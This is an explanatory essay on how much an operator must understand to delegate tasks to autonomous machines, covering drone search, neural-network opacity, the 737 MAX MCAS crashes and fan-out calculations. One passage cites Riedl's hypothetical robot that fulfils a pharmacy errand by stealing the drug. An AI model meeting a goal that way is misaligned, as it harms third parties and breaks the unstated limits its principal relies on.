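# Transparency and Autonomous Execution: How Much an Operator Must Understand to Delegate a Task to a Machine

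## Handing a task to a learned system

Delegating to a machine means giving it a task and some freedom in how to carry it out. Engineers were already studying this in the 1970s for undersea vehicles. People now also delegate to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The operator, who may be a trained controller or someone at home with a laptop, hands over the task and answers for the result. Engineers have long asked how much the operator must understand about the machine. Machine learning has made this question harder because even the makers of a learned system cannot readily follow its inner workings.

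An operator might use eight small drones to search hill country for a missing walker. Each drone carries a camera, picks its own route inside an area the operator has marked on a map, and runs an image-recognition program that flags anything resembling a person. The operator sits at one screen and talks by radio to a rescue team on the ground.

*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, reports that US civil rules forbid one person to fly, command or act as visual observer for more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. The rule reflects how much attention direct control takes, but technology already allows one person to supervise more aircraft. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran trials in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, some of them with communications offline and GPS unavailable. Another DARPA programme considered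 teams of up to 250 air and ground robots.

### The price of a report

Supervising the aircraft takes attention too. *Eye-Tracking Metrics for Task-Based Supervisory Control* (2015) is a pilot study of people running simulated missions with four or eight uncrewed vehicles. It starts from the premise that information overload can impair the performance of operators in search and surveillance, with potentially catastrophic results.

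Suppose, as a modest example, that each of the eight aircraft sends a report every two minutes and the operator needs ten seconds to read and judge each one. The reports then take up 80 of every 120 seconds. If each report also gave the aircraft's reason for what it did, and the reason took another ten seconds, the operator would need 160 seconds for every 120 available and would fall behind even with no radio to answer and no map to look at.

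Operators delegate to free their attention, but every report they read takes some of it back. Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency* that if automation is to save any mental work, people in most circumstances cannot be aware of everything it is doing and why. Yet an operator who reads nothing cannot notice that a drone has been circling a reservoir for half an hour. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) describes a prototype in which drones explain their own behaviour on screen, on the view that people working with several drones need to monitor all of them and keep an accurate picture of the mission. Both positions are reasonable, but an operator with limited attention can't simply adopt both.

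### Delegating, using a tool, taking advice

In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller took his definition of delegation from human workplaces. A supervisor delegates when they have authority over a subordinate but do not direct every part of the task. The supervisor sets the agenda, broadly or in detail, and the subordinate keeps some authority over exactly how to carry it out. Handing over more authority saves the supervisor more work.

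Miller listed five ways to instruct a subordinate, and the search operator could use any of them. The operator could give a goal ("find the walker"), a plan ("sweep the valley in strips, then the ridge"), something to avoid ("stay away from the railway line") or something the search must include ("check the stone hut"). The operator could also give a policy, a general statement of what counts as better or worse, such as "a faint sighting near water matters more than a clear one on the road". These instructions can be brief. In a prototype Miller helped build, a person could produce a workable mission plan for several combat aircraft with as few as five selections on a screen.

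A tool leaves no such gap between instruction and action. When the operator turns a joystick and the camera turns with it, the operator has made every choice. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) make a similar distinction in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper on AI agents. They normally reserve "delegation" for tasks more complex than a subroutine would handle, and their definition includes a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability.

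Advice differs from delegation in who makes the decision. If the program marks a promising gully on the map and the operator chooses where to send an aircraft, the operator has taken advice and has to know enough to weigh it. The economists Brandts and Cooper (2025), who studied managers and their agents through a three-player game, describe delegation as giving up control in exchange for no longer having to extract information from the agents. This description fits the search operator well. Demanding full information undercuts the exchange, because the operator would give up control and still have to extract the information.

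Letting a machine choose how to do a task saves the operator work, but the machine may choose a method the operator didn't expect. Riedl (2019), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, imagines a sick person who sends a robot to a pharmacy for a prescription drug and wants it back as fast as possible. The robot goes behind the counter, takes the drug and comes home without paying, which meets the stated goal but is robbery. A human helper would have paid without being told to. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, calls such unspoken rules and priorities a "backplane", and points out that an operator who tried to spell them all out would be programming rather than delegating, and would have to foresee every contingency.

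### Levels and stages of automation

Autonomous execution means that the machine carries out a task without a person watching or approving each action. It often accompanies delegation, but either can occur without the other. A washing machine runs its cycle unwatched but has almost no discretion. A search aircraft might plan its whole route but need the operator's approval before each leg.

Supervisory control falls between steering by hand and full autonomy. A person gives instructions from time to time and monitors the results, while a computer handles the moment-to-moment control. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied it for remotely controlled vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects from it. Their report introduced a ten-step scale that engineers still use. A compressed version follows.

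| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything up to giving the computer a finished decision to execute |
| 2 | The computer works out the options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and announces it in time for the person to stop it |
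| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and determines whether the person should hear about it |
| 10 | The computer determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it |

Fully autonomous execution begins at level 7, because at level 6 the operator still has to watch for announcements. From level 7 to level 9, the machine's share of the work stays the same and only the reporting changes. An operator who moves the aircraft's search from level 7 to level 8 no longer receives reports without asking for them, which saves reading time but makes it easier to miss something.

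A single number is too coarse to describe the level of automation in most real systems. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman and two US Army researchers later worked on applying the model to operators who supervise several uncrewed vehicles.

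The search system's level of automation varies by stage. Gathering is highly automated because the aircraft choose their own routes and point their own cameras. Analysis is also highly automated, since the image program sorts thousands of frames and shows the operator only the few it flags. Deciding stays at level 5 because an aircraft that flags something proposes a closer look and waits for the operator's approval. Acting is highly automated because the aircraft, once approved, flies there unaided.

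The operator formally makes the decision, but does so using only the frames that the image program has selected, and cannot approve a closer look at a walker the program discarded one stage earlier. The value of the operator's approval therefore depends on the analysis stage, which was built by machine learning.

### How training produces a black box

The image program is a neural network, and nobody wrote its rules for spotting a person. A camera frame enters the network as a grid of numbers that record colour and brightness at each point. The network multiplies these numbers by other numbers, its weights, and adds up the products. It then applies a simple function to the sums, such as one that turns every negative sum into zero, and repeats the same kind of arithmetic on the results. After many rounds, the network produces a single number between 0 and 1, and the program flags the frame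 if that number is high enough.

Everything depends on the weights, of which there may be many millions. They start out random, and the first outputs are worthless. Training improves them in a loop:

1. The training program runs the network on a photograph that people have already labelled, with 1 for "person" and 0 for "no person".
2. A formula called the loss measures how far the output lies from the label. If the photograph shows a person, an output of 0.3 gives a larger loss than an output of 0.9.
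3. For each weight *w*, calculus shows whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss *L*, and how steeply.
4. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, the new weight is *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* sets the size of the step.

The training loop runs over a very large number of photographs until the loss stops falling. It never checks why the system got an answer right, so the system can learn any pattern in the photographs that lowers the loss. The developers end up with a very long list of numbers that contains no explicit rule about heads or shoulders.

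Riedl says a system can be called a "black box" either because the user cannot find out what algorithm it uses or because it is too complicated to inspect easily. A company can solve the first problem by publishing its code, but not the second, which is the one black-box learning has. Someone could read all of a network's weights and still not know why it flagged a particular boulder. Riedl notes that even AI experts can have a hard time interpreting such models.

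Developers test the network on labelled photographs that they kept out of training. If it gets 98 out of 100 right, they know how often it was correct but not which features of the pictures it used. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) collects cases where networks used the wrong features. One network seemed to classify cows well until researchers tested it on cows away from their usual grassland, where it failed because it had been using the grass to identify them.

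The search network could fail in the same way. If most of the people in its training photographs wore orange jackets, it may have learned to detect orange, because that was an easy way to lower the loss. The test photographs came from the same collection, so detecting orange worked on them too, and the network got an excellent score. But the missing walker is wearing grey, so the network could fail to find them.

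A test can expose a shortcut of this kind if it separates the cue from the thing that matters. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes such a test for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. During training, each task tends to appear with an irrelevant visual cue, so a robot can succeed by following either one. Tests that keep the familiar pairs, task A with cue A and task B with cue B, cannot show which one the robot follows. The researchers therefore pair task A with cue B and task B with cue A, and count how often the robot attempts the task that matches the cue. For the search network, the equivalent test would use people in grey jackets and empty orange tents. However, testers can check only the cues they think of, such as the jackets, and a network can pick up a great many.

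The difficulty persists in larger systems. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by Computer Weekly, found that even developers often have difficulty predicting how and why general-purpose models behave as they do, and that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world.

A rule that an engineer wrote by hand is easier to understand. Miller mentions uncrewed aircraft that return to a designated point when they lose the control signal. Such a rule might tell the aircraft to climb to 120 metres and fly to the launch site if no signal arrives for ten seconds. An operator can read this and work out what the aircraft will do in a place where it has never flown. The operator can also notice that a ridge on the way home rises to 150 metres, and an engineer can fix the rule by changing one number. Large hand-written programs can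 also be hard to understand, so the difference is one of degree, but it is a big one. Developers cannot simply go back to rules, because nobody knows how to describe, in terms of brightness and colour, what a person half hidden under a gorse bush looks like from the air. That is why they trained a network.

### What the operator has to ask

Before launch, the operator needs to know what the system will do. Miller argued that to delegate at all, a supervisor must know the subordinate's abilities and limits, and must give closer instructions and oversight where there is doubt. The operator can learn what the return-home rule will do by reading it. For the image network, the operator has only its past results, which came from different hills and jackets.

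Once the aircraft are up, the operator needs a way to tell if something goes wrong. Some errors are easy to catch, as when the network flags a boulder and the operator looks at the frame and dismisses it. But the operator gets no frame or alert when the network misses a walker. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring. Event-triggered monitoring requires the least attention, but here the event is a flag from the same network that may be at fault.

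Accounts of delegation differ on who is responsible if the search fails. Miller holds that the supervisor keeps overall responsibility and that a subordinate that stays within its instructions is not to blame. Riedl likewise attributes the pharmacy robbery to the person who left part of the goal unstated. Tomašev and colleagues, by contrast, treat delegation as passing responsibility on. The case of the grey coat doesn't fit comfortably with any of these views. The operator's instructions were sound and the aircraft followed them, but the mistake came from a set of photographs that the operator never saw.

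## Two opposite meanings of transparency

Engineers use "transparent" in two opposite senses. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report for the nuclear industry, calls them "seeing into" and "seeing through". Operators see into a machine when they can see its goals, activities, inner workings and effects. They see through it when it runs so smoothly that they notice only the task, much as a driver feels the road and not the steering linkage. People who study how operators work with automation usually mean seeing into, while engineers of remote-controlled machines and computer networks usually mean seeing through.

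The search operator's screen could be designed for either aim. A screen for seeing into the system would show all eight routes, the battery levels, the image program's score for each frame and the reason for every change of course, but reading it would leave the operator little time for the radio. A screen for seeing through the system would be a plain map that stays empty until there is somewhere to send the rescue team, so the operator couldn't tell from it that an aircraft was circling the reservoir.

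The conflict between understanding a machine and leaving it to work alone is therefore a choice between two design aims. Seeing into a machine lets the operator step in, but it takes attention. Seeing through it frees that attention, but suits only functions the operator will not have to interrupt. Skraaning and colleagues cite electronic stability control, which silently corrects a skidding car and saves thousands of lives a year. They see little technical reason to make its workings visible to drivers. They also warn that showing operators everything about an advanced system would almost certainly overload them. Yet they found no guidance on how to choose between the two aims.

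### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's engines were larger than the old ones and sat further forward and higher on the wing. As a result, the nose tended to pitch up in a sharp, high-speed turn that pilots fly for certification but would not expect to fly with passengers. Boeing wrote software to correct this, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a large surface on the tail.

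According to a statement of facts that Boeing accepted in a 2025 agreement with the US Justice Department, MCAS could at first act only in that high-speed turn, at roughly Mach 0.6 to 0.8. Boeing later extended the range down to about Mach 0.2, which covers nearly all of an ordinary flight, including the minutes after takeoff.

Pilots knew none of this. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, traces how this happened. In 2012 Boeing engineers considered a dedicated warning for MCAS failures, but the company combined it with the alert for an older system called speed trim. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to speed trim, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a more powerful version, and within hours the company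 asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

Training costs explain much of this secrecy. Boeing wanted the FAA to require no more than "Level B" training, which pilots moving from the previous 737 could finish on a tablet in a few hours. A stricter requirement could have meant sessions in a full flight simulator. According to the agreed statement, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX discovered in November 2016 that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and concealed this from the FAA group that set the training level. The Justice Department put Boeing's saving on simulator training at $243.6 million.

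Skraaning and colleagues interpret the removal of MCAS from the manual as a deliberate switch from seeing into the system to seeing through it. They add that Boeing's designers may have worried about showing pilots too many indications. But seeing through a function requires that nobody will need to notice it, and Boeing did not ensure this. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors, and it could act any number of times. Boeing expected pilots to correct any malfunction, although most of them did not know MCAS existed. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds.

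On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia flew a 737 MAX with a faulty angle sensor that a mechanic had just installed. MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to hold it up. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them to use two switches that cut power to the electric trim motor, which moves the stabilizer. They landed safely. The captain recorded the warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

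A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next day. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, reconstructs the flight. During takeoff the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and alerts then showed that the left and right instruments gave different speeds and altitudes. The pilots were facing a confusing emergency before MCAS did anything. When they retracted the flaps, a routine step, they unknowingly armed it. The captain repeatedly used a thumb switch to undo its nose-down movements, without saying so aloud. After 21 activations he handed the controls to the first officer, who did not correct enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed all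 157 on board.

On the earlier 737, a pilot could stop the trim motor by pulling back on the control column, the natural response to a falling nose. But MCAS had to be able to push the nose down while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this cut-off whenever MCAS was lowering the nose. This added to the confusion, because pulling back still stopped the motor when the autopilot or speed trim was moving the stabilizer, and no instrument showed which system was moving it. As Barshi and colleagues point out, the designer could predict the system's behaviour completely, but the pilot could not.

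### A black box only to its operators

Engineers wrote the rules for MCAS; the system did not learn them from data. The rules were short. If the angle and speed passed certain thresholds, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second up to a target, waited five seconds, and repeated if the readings were still too high. Anyone who had these rules could work out what a single bad sensor would do. In Riedl's terms, MCAS was a black box only because its users could not find out what the algorithm was. Boeing could have explained it to them in a page of text, but nobody could write such a page for the search network.

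The crashes therefore show that operators can be helpless with a system that its makers can read, not that learned systems are dangerous because people cannot read them. Even the makers may not have read the system. The MAX's chief project engineer told congressional staff that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

Telling the pilots might not have been enough, either. Barshi and colleagues note that the Ethiopian crew supposedly knew about MCAS and had refreshed their training on how to disable it. The chairman of the NTSB, the US accident investigator, said that in both accidents the crews faced many alarms at once and did not react as Boeing and the FAA had assumed. Barshi, Degani and colleagues later identified a flaw that no display could remove (*Models of Human-Automation Systems*, 2024). The control column always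 stopped nose-up trim but only sometimes stopped nose-down trim.

Boeing eventually changed MCAS itself so that it acts only once. According to PBS's *DOJ reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution*, it is also now less powerful and uses both sensors. Skraaning and colleagues speculate that a hidden MCAS might have been safe if Boeing had built it more reliably from the start. So many things were wrong at once that we cannot tell from this case which of the two aims was right for MCAS.

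An opaque neural network is also not an example of seeing through. Skraaning and colleagues observe that such opacity comes from the technology and is not a design goal. Reliability is what makes a function fit to run unnoticed, and a network can be opaque without being reliable. A search operator who can neither understand the image program nor rely on it has to keep checking frames, so the program doesn't free up any time.

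### Three levels of seeing into

A designer who wants operators to see into the machine must still decide what to show them. Barshi and colleagues recall the questions pilots asked when automated flight controls first reached airline cockpits: what is it doing now, why is it doing that, how did I get here, and what will it do next?

The best-known scheme for answering such questions is Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency, or SAT, which Jessie Chen and other US military researchers developed for people who work with computer agents. It has three levels, modelled on the idea that people perceive a situation, then understand it, then project it forward. For one of the search aircraft, they might look like this:

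1. **What the agent is doing.** Aircraft 3 has left its strip and is flying to the stone hut.
2. **Why.** The image program flagged a shape beside the hut, and the light is fading.
3. **What will follow.** It will arrive in four minutes and will probably not have enough battery to finish its strip.

Designers usually stack the levels, so an operator who gets the third also gets the first two, and each level adds something to read.

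Skraaning and colleagues found that designers apply the levels inconsistently. Some displays put information at the wrong level or repeat it at several. Even displays from the laboratory that proposed SAT differ from one another in this way. This can happen because one fact can fit several levels. A low battery, for example, is part of the aircraft's present state, a reason for it to turn back and a sign of what will follow, so it could go at any of the three levels.

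If two teams each test "level 2" but show their operators different things, nobody can tell from their results which information helped. The experiments have produced mixed results, and Skraaning and colleagues consider SAT unproven as a basis for design. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's review for the US military, takes a more favourable view of displays that show operators what a system is doing, but the committee also found that the information shown in such studies varies widely. Despite the criticism, an operator who may have to step in still needs answers to the pilots' questions under any scheme.

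### Models people can follow and explanations added afterwards

The second SAT level requires a system to give its reasons, but a learned system may not have reasons in any form that a person can follow. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguished models that people can understand directly from models that need a separate explanation afterwards.

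In the strictest sense, people understand a model directly if they can simulate it, working through every step from input to output in a reasonable time. Suppose the search program used a heat camera and a simple score. A spot gets two points if it is much warmer than the ground, one if it is between half a metre and two metres long, and one if it has moved since the last frame. The program flags anything with three points or more. An operator can do this sum mentally, and can see before launch that the program will never flag a walker wrapped in a foil blanket that hides body heat, because the walker can score at most two.

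Nobody can simulate the image network by hand. If it has ten million weights, a person doing one multiplication a second without sleep would need almost four months to process a single frame. Lipton pointed out that the type of model does not determine whether a person can simulate it, because a list of rules can grow so long that it is harder to follow than a small neural network.

Developers can instead leave the network as it is and explain its outputs afterwards. One method is to cover small patches of a photograph in turn, run the network again each time, and see where the score falls most. If covering some lichen on a boulder lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.2, the operator learns that the lichen mattered, but not whether its colour or its outline was responsible, or whether the network will make the same mistake on the next hill. The explanation comes from a separate calculation, so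 it can also be wrong about how the network produced the flag.

Skraaning and colleagues note that AI developers originally devised both approaches for their own use, not for operators. For operators of future power plants, they suggest aiming for "attainable comprehension", a level between full understanding and none. Operators would get a simplified account of an otherwise opaque system, good enough for them to justify relying on it. The researchers compare this to a translucent box but found no worked-out method for designing one.

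### Interpretability and predictability

The National Academies quote one definition of transparency as "the understandability and predictability of the system". A system can have either of these properties without the other.

A clerk in a sorting office can glance at a handwritten postcode and predict what a neural network will read, because the network nearly always reads what the clerk reads. The clerk can plan the day's work around the network even though nobody can explain exactly how it tells a 1 from a 7. As with the search network's test scores, the clerk's predictions hold only while new cases resemble earlier ones.

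With MCAS it was the other way round. Investigators could explain its nose-down movements from the sensor readings and the written rules, but the pilots had to know within seconds whether pulling back would work. They could not have worked out the logic of the trim system in that time, with the column shaking and several alarms sounding. The National Academies similarly distinguish "display transparency", which lets people understand in real time what a system is doing, from "explainability", which lets them understand its reasons afterwards. The committee expects people in fast-moving work to base their decisions mainly on the display. Explanations would mostly help them understand the system better for next time.

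An operator can therefore reasonably delegate a task based on good predictions alone, as the clerk does. Explanations matter more after a prediction fails, because someone then has to find out whether it will fail again.

### The model, the plan, the action and the record

An operator may be able to see some parts of a system's work and not others, though people often treat transparency as a single property. It helps to separate the model that produces the outputs, the plan for the task, each action, and the record of what the system has done.

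| Object | Question it answers | Search aircraft | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | How does the system get from inputs to outputs? | The image network's weights, which nobody can follow | The rules of MCAS, which Boeing left out of the pilots' manual |
| Plan | What will it do next? | The strips that each aircraft will fly, drawn on a map | Nothing told pilots that MCAS could act again after five seconds |
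| Single action | What is it doing now, and why? | Aircraft 3 turns towards the hut because of a flagged frame | The trim wheels beside the pilots turned, but no display showed which system was turning them |
| Record | What has it done so far? | The ground that each camera has covered | A log entry that listed the warnings but not the switches that solved the problem |

SAT deals mainly with the action and the plan, whereas Lipton's test of whether a person can simulate a system applies to the model. A display could therefore meet all three SAT levels while the network behind it remained a black box.

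An operator can still check other parts of a system when its model is opaque. The search operator cannot interpret the image network but can check the planned strips before launch and see that none of them crosses the north side of the ridge. Afterwards, the record of covered ground would show the same gap, whatever its cause. It would not show a walker whom a camera filmed but the network missed, so someone would have to look through the discarded frames to find that error.

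The same applies to an AI agent asked to remove duplicate entries from a company's customer files. The user could never read the weights of its model, which may number in the billions. But the agent's plan might have only five steps, which the user could read in a minute. Each action might be a command, such as merging two entries, and the user could read the log of every changed entry in an hour.

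Which object is most useful depends on who needs it and when. The second Lion Air crew would have benefited from a better record of the previous flight. The House committee concluded that the missing entry about the switches deprived them of information that could have helped them identify the problem and respond to it. The entry needed only to record that the nose had kept dropping and that the two switches had stopped it, with no explanation of MCAS.

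## What watching costs, and what not watching costs

Christopher Miller argues that people usually let a machine work alone because the operator already has too much to do or because nobody can reach the machine, as when an enemy jams a drone's signal. But, as with the search operator's reports, reading explanations during the task uses up some of the attention that delegation saves. The loss is worst at the busiest moments, when the operator most needs the machine's help.

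The first premise does not hold for all automation. Boeing added MCAS to change how an aircraft handled, not because pilots were short of attention. The second premise is a matter of degree, since reading a well-designed timeline can replace the slower work of comparing columns of arrival times. But Miller shows that designers should subtract reading time from the attention a machine saves, and he complains that researchers seldom do. Researchers have generally found that transparent displays leave operators better informed and often improve performance. Few have measured the workload of operators who were already overloaded, and some relied on coarse questionnaires.

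### Planning before and debriefing after

Miller proposes moving the explanation to times when the operator is less busy, an approach he calls displaced transparency. The operator learns what the machine will do and why while planning the task, and what it actually did in a debriefing afterwards.

He illustrates this with a reconnaissance mission. A supervisor and a subordinate, which could be a machine, agree that the subordinate will fly in for an hour and then search for an hour. If it has found a target by then, it will monitor the target for another hour; if not, it will fly to an exit point. Forty-five minutes in, the supervisor has heard nothing but knows from the plan that the subordinate is still flying in, that it is roughly in a certain place, and that it will start searching in fifteen minutes. The plan has covered all three SAT levels in advance.

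The plan also makes later messages more informative. If the subordinate reports after two hours that it is monitoring, the supervisor can infer that it found a target. If it then reports a fuel leak, both sides already know roughly where it is, how far it must fly home and which objective they will have to give up.

An operator who runs ten aircraft for three hours and attends to each one every ten minutes has 180 interactions. Reading a half-minute explanation at each would take an hour and a half. If most of the explanations repeated the same few reasons, a planning session could cover those reasons once and save much of that time.

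The evidence that this works comes from human teams. Entin and Serfaty (1999), in *Adaptive Team Coordination*, trained teams to cope with stress by relying less on explicit messages and more on a shared understanding of the task and of one another's jobs. The teams performed better than they had before the training, and better than a control group. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, pooled studies of 2,136 people and found that debriefings improved performance by about 25% on average. Neither study tested machines, and a human colleague can often tell when a plan has stopped making sense.

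Miller explains why planning and debriefing help by borrowing an idea from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues, who treat an explanation as a way to reconcile two models of a task. Nobody needs an explanation for a decision they would have made themselves, so people who have planned together need fewer. But people ask for explanations only when they notice a disagreement. If the search operator believes that the image program detects people when it actually detects orange jackets, the operator won't think to ask about jackets at the briefing.

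Plans also fail in unforeseen cases, and Miller accepts that instructions to a subordinate cannot cover everything. Suppose mist fills the valley during the search. The aircraft keep flying their strips as agreed, so the operator knows where they are but wrongly assumes that their cameras can see the ground. An operator can monitor less by asking only for reports of deviations, but a machine can report only the deviations it can detect. Engineers could add a check for mist once somebody had thought of it, but a learned system can fail without any sign in many ways that nobody has anticipated.

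A debriefing might catch such failures, because someone can then review the discarded frames without hurry, but it comes too late for the current walker. Debriefing therefore suits recurring work with reversible mistakes. For a rare or irreversible action, the operator needs the important information in advance or has to watch for it at the time.

### Neglect time and fan-out

How much explanation an operator has time for depends on how long each machine can go without attention. Olsen and Goodrich proposed a way to calculate this in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. A robot's effectiveness tends to fall the longer it goes without attention. Neglect time, *NT*, is how long its effectiveness stays above the minimum the operator will accept. Interaction time, *IT*, is how long the operator then needs to get the robot working acceptably again.

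Each robot takes up *IT*/(*NT* + *IT*) of the operator's time. Fan-out, *FO*, is the number of robots that one operator can manage at once, and it equals one divided by that fraction:

*FO* = (*NT* + *IT*)/*IT* = *NT*/*IT* + 1

The "+ 1" is the robot that the operator is attending to while the others work.

If a search aircraft can fly acceptably for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can manage 9/1 + 1 = 10 aircraft. Suppose a new display gives each aircraft's reasons and takes 30 seconds to read at every interaction. Each interaction then takes 1.5 minutes, and the operator can manage only 9/1.5 + 1 = 7 aircraft. To get back to ten, each aircraft would have to fly acceptably for 13.5 minutes between interactions, which the display might make possible by helping the operator give better instructions.

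Even these numbers are too high, because an operator with ten aircraft would be busy every second. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which performance became significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the operator should have seven aircraft without the new display and fewer than five with it.

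A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that engineers could lengthen it by making a robot drive more slowly. They also imagine a robot that takes its orders in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take so much effort that the operator would be worse off.

Neglect time also depends on the operator. Olsen and Goodrich observed that people who distrust a robot step in much sooner. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore separates how long a robot can work unaided from how long its operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and the achieved fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between the actual and believed times grows. In the study that tested this model, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out. If our operator checks every aircraft after four minutes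 instead of nine, the original formula gives a fan-out of only five. Learning the aircraft's real limits before launch could recover some of the lost capacity without giving the operator more to read in flight.

### Vehicles that wait

The original formula assumes that a vehicle gets attention as soon as it needs it. In practice it may have to wait because the operator is dealing with another vehicle, or because the operator has not noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add both delays as a wait time, *WT*:

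*FO* = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1

They measured these delays in a simulation in which 12 people, most with military or piloting experience, each supervised four armed drones. The drones flew themselves along planned routes, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each operator used one of four versions of the software, the simplest of which showed the schedule as a table of text. In most versions the operator gave the commands to arm and fire, but the most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

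Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when they were queued for the operator's attention, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed that they needed it. Including these waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The drop was smallest with the most automated version, though its operators still failed to notice some problems.

One version highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and recommended schedule changes. Its operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and in the busier sessions they left problems unnoticed for significantly longer than users of the most automated version. Only three people used each version, so the comparison is weak, but it fits Miller's warning that extra information can distract.

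Wait time also complicates the case against the explanatory display. The table below applies the corrected formula to the search aircraft, with times in minutes.

| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Wait time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display, no waiting | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Display that takes 30 seconds to read | 9 | 1.5 | 0 | 7 |
| The same display, with longer neglect time | 13.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 10 |
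| No display, and problems wait a minute | 9 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Display that ends the one-minute wait | 9 | 1.5 | 0 | 7 |

If problems would otherwise go unnoticed for a minute on average, a display that eliminates this delay but takes half a minute to read raises fan-out from 5.5 to 7. A display can therefore raise fan-out without lengthening neglect time, as long as it saves more waiting time than it takes to read. A simple alarm might save as much waiting time and take two seconds to read.

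### Staffing driverless taxis

The driverless taxi company Waymo employs remote assistants who help when a car cannot work out how to proceed. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time as of 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. In China, according to the website Human Progress, regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars but have since loosened the rule.

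If all 3,000 cars were on the road and the assistants were always busy, a fan-out of 43 would mean that neglect time was 42 times interaction time. A car that needed one minute of help would then drive for 42 minutes before needing more. Some cars are parked or charging, which lowers the real ratio, but assistants presumably spend some time waiting for requests, which raises it.

Weekly totals avoid the problem of parked cars. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo reports more than 400,000 rides a week. That is at most about 1.75 minutes of an assistant's time per ride, including any time spent waiting.

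Nobody outside the companies can calculate the real neglect time. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often their cars need help. All seven refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Waymo's remote assistants do not monitor the cars. They give advice when a car requests it, and the driving system can accept or reject that advice. This removes most of the work of monitoring, but the car has to detect when it needs help, and the assistant has to understand an unfamiliar scene quickly. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey describes an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Every company had assured the senator that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. The office did not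 establish why the assistant was wrong, so it is unclear from this case whether someone who had been watching would have done better.

### The ironies of automation

Not watching has a drawback that the fan-out formula leaves out. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what happens to operators of industrial plants when machines take over most of their work. Designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including taking over when something goes wrong.

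Taking over from the automation requires more skill than routine operation, but the automation has removed the routine work that kept operators in practice. Operators also know less about the current state of the plant, because they have not been making the decisions that led to it. Bainbridge observed that some early automated plants ran well because their operators had learned the work by hand, an advantage the next generation would not have.

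Watching a machine closely is difficult. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. If the computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or weighs more information, the operator cannot check each decision in time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

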